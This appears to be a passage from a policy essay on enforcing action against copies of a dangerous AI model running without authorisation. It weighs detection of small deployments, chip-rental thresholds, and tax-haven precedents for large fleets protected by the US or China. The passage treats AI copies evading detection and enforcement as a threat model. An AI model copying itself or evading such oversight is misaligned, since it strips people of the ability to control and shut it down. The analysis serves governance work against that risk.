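When only a few copies are running in a cooperative country, the delay comes from detecting them. Faster treaties wouldn't help much, since the government is already willing to act. Better customer checks at cloud companies and quicker reports from victims might. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware, so their copies would be somewhat easier to find than those of small models.

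Enforcement is easiest against large fleets in cooperative countries. Speed gives them almost no protection, because most of the copies would have nowhere else to run.

*A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (Haufler and Kato, 2024) analyses the 15% minimum tax, which applies only to firms above a certain size. Countries can still offer small firms a lower rate. Governments accepted that gap because big multinationals account for most of the money at stake. The American rule on renting chips also has a threshold, of roughly 760 H100s, which makes sense in the same way for training leading models. It could be a serious mistake for running a dangerous model, because 760 H100s can run 47 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and the harm may not depend on the number of copies.

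A large fleet in a haven comes closest to the original worry, and the corporate precedent is troubling here because the hardest country to bring into the tax system was the United States. Nobody could threaten the largest economy as the G20 had threatened small havens.

Most AI computing power is in the United States, and China has much of the rest. Washington can put pressure on Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates by restricting chip exports. Those restrictions wouldn't help other governments deal with a dangerous AI fleet that Washington chose to protect, and they would have only a limited effect on one in China, which makes some of its own chips. Neither fleet would need to move to escape enforcement.
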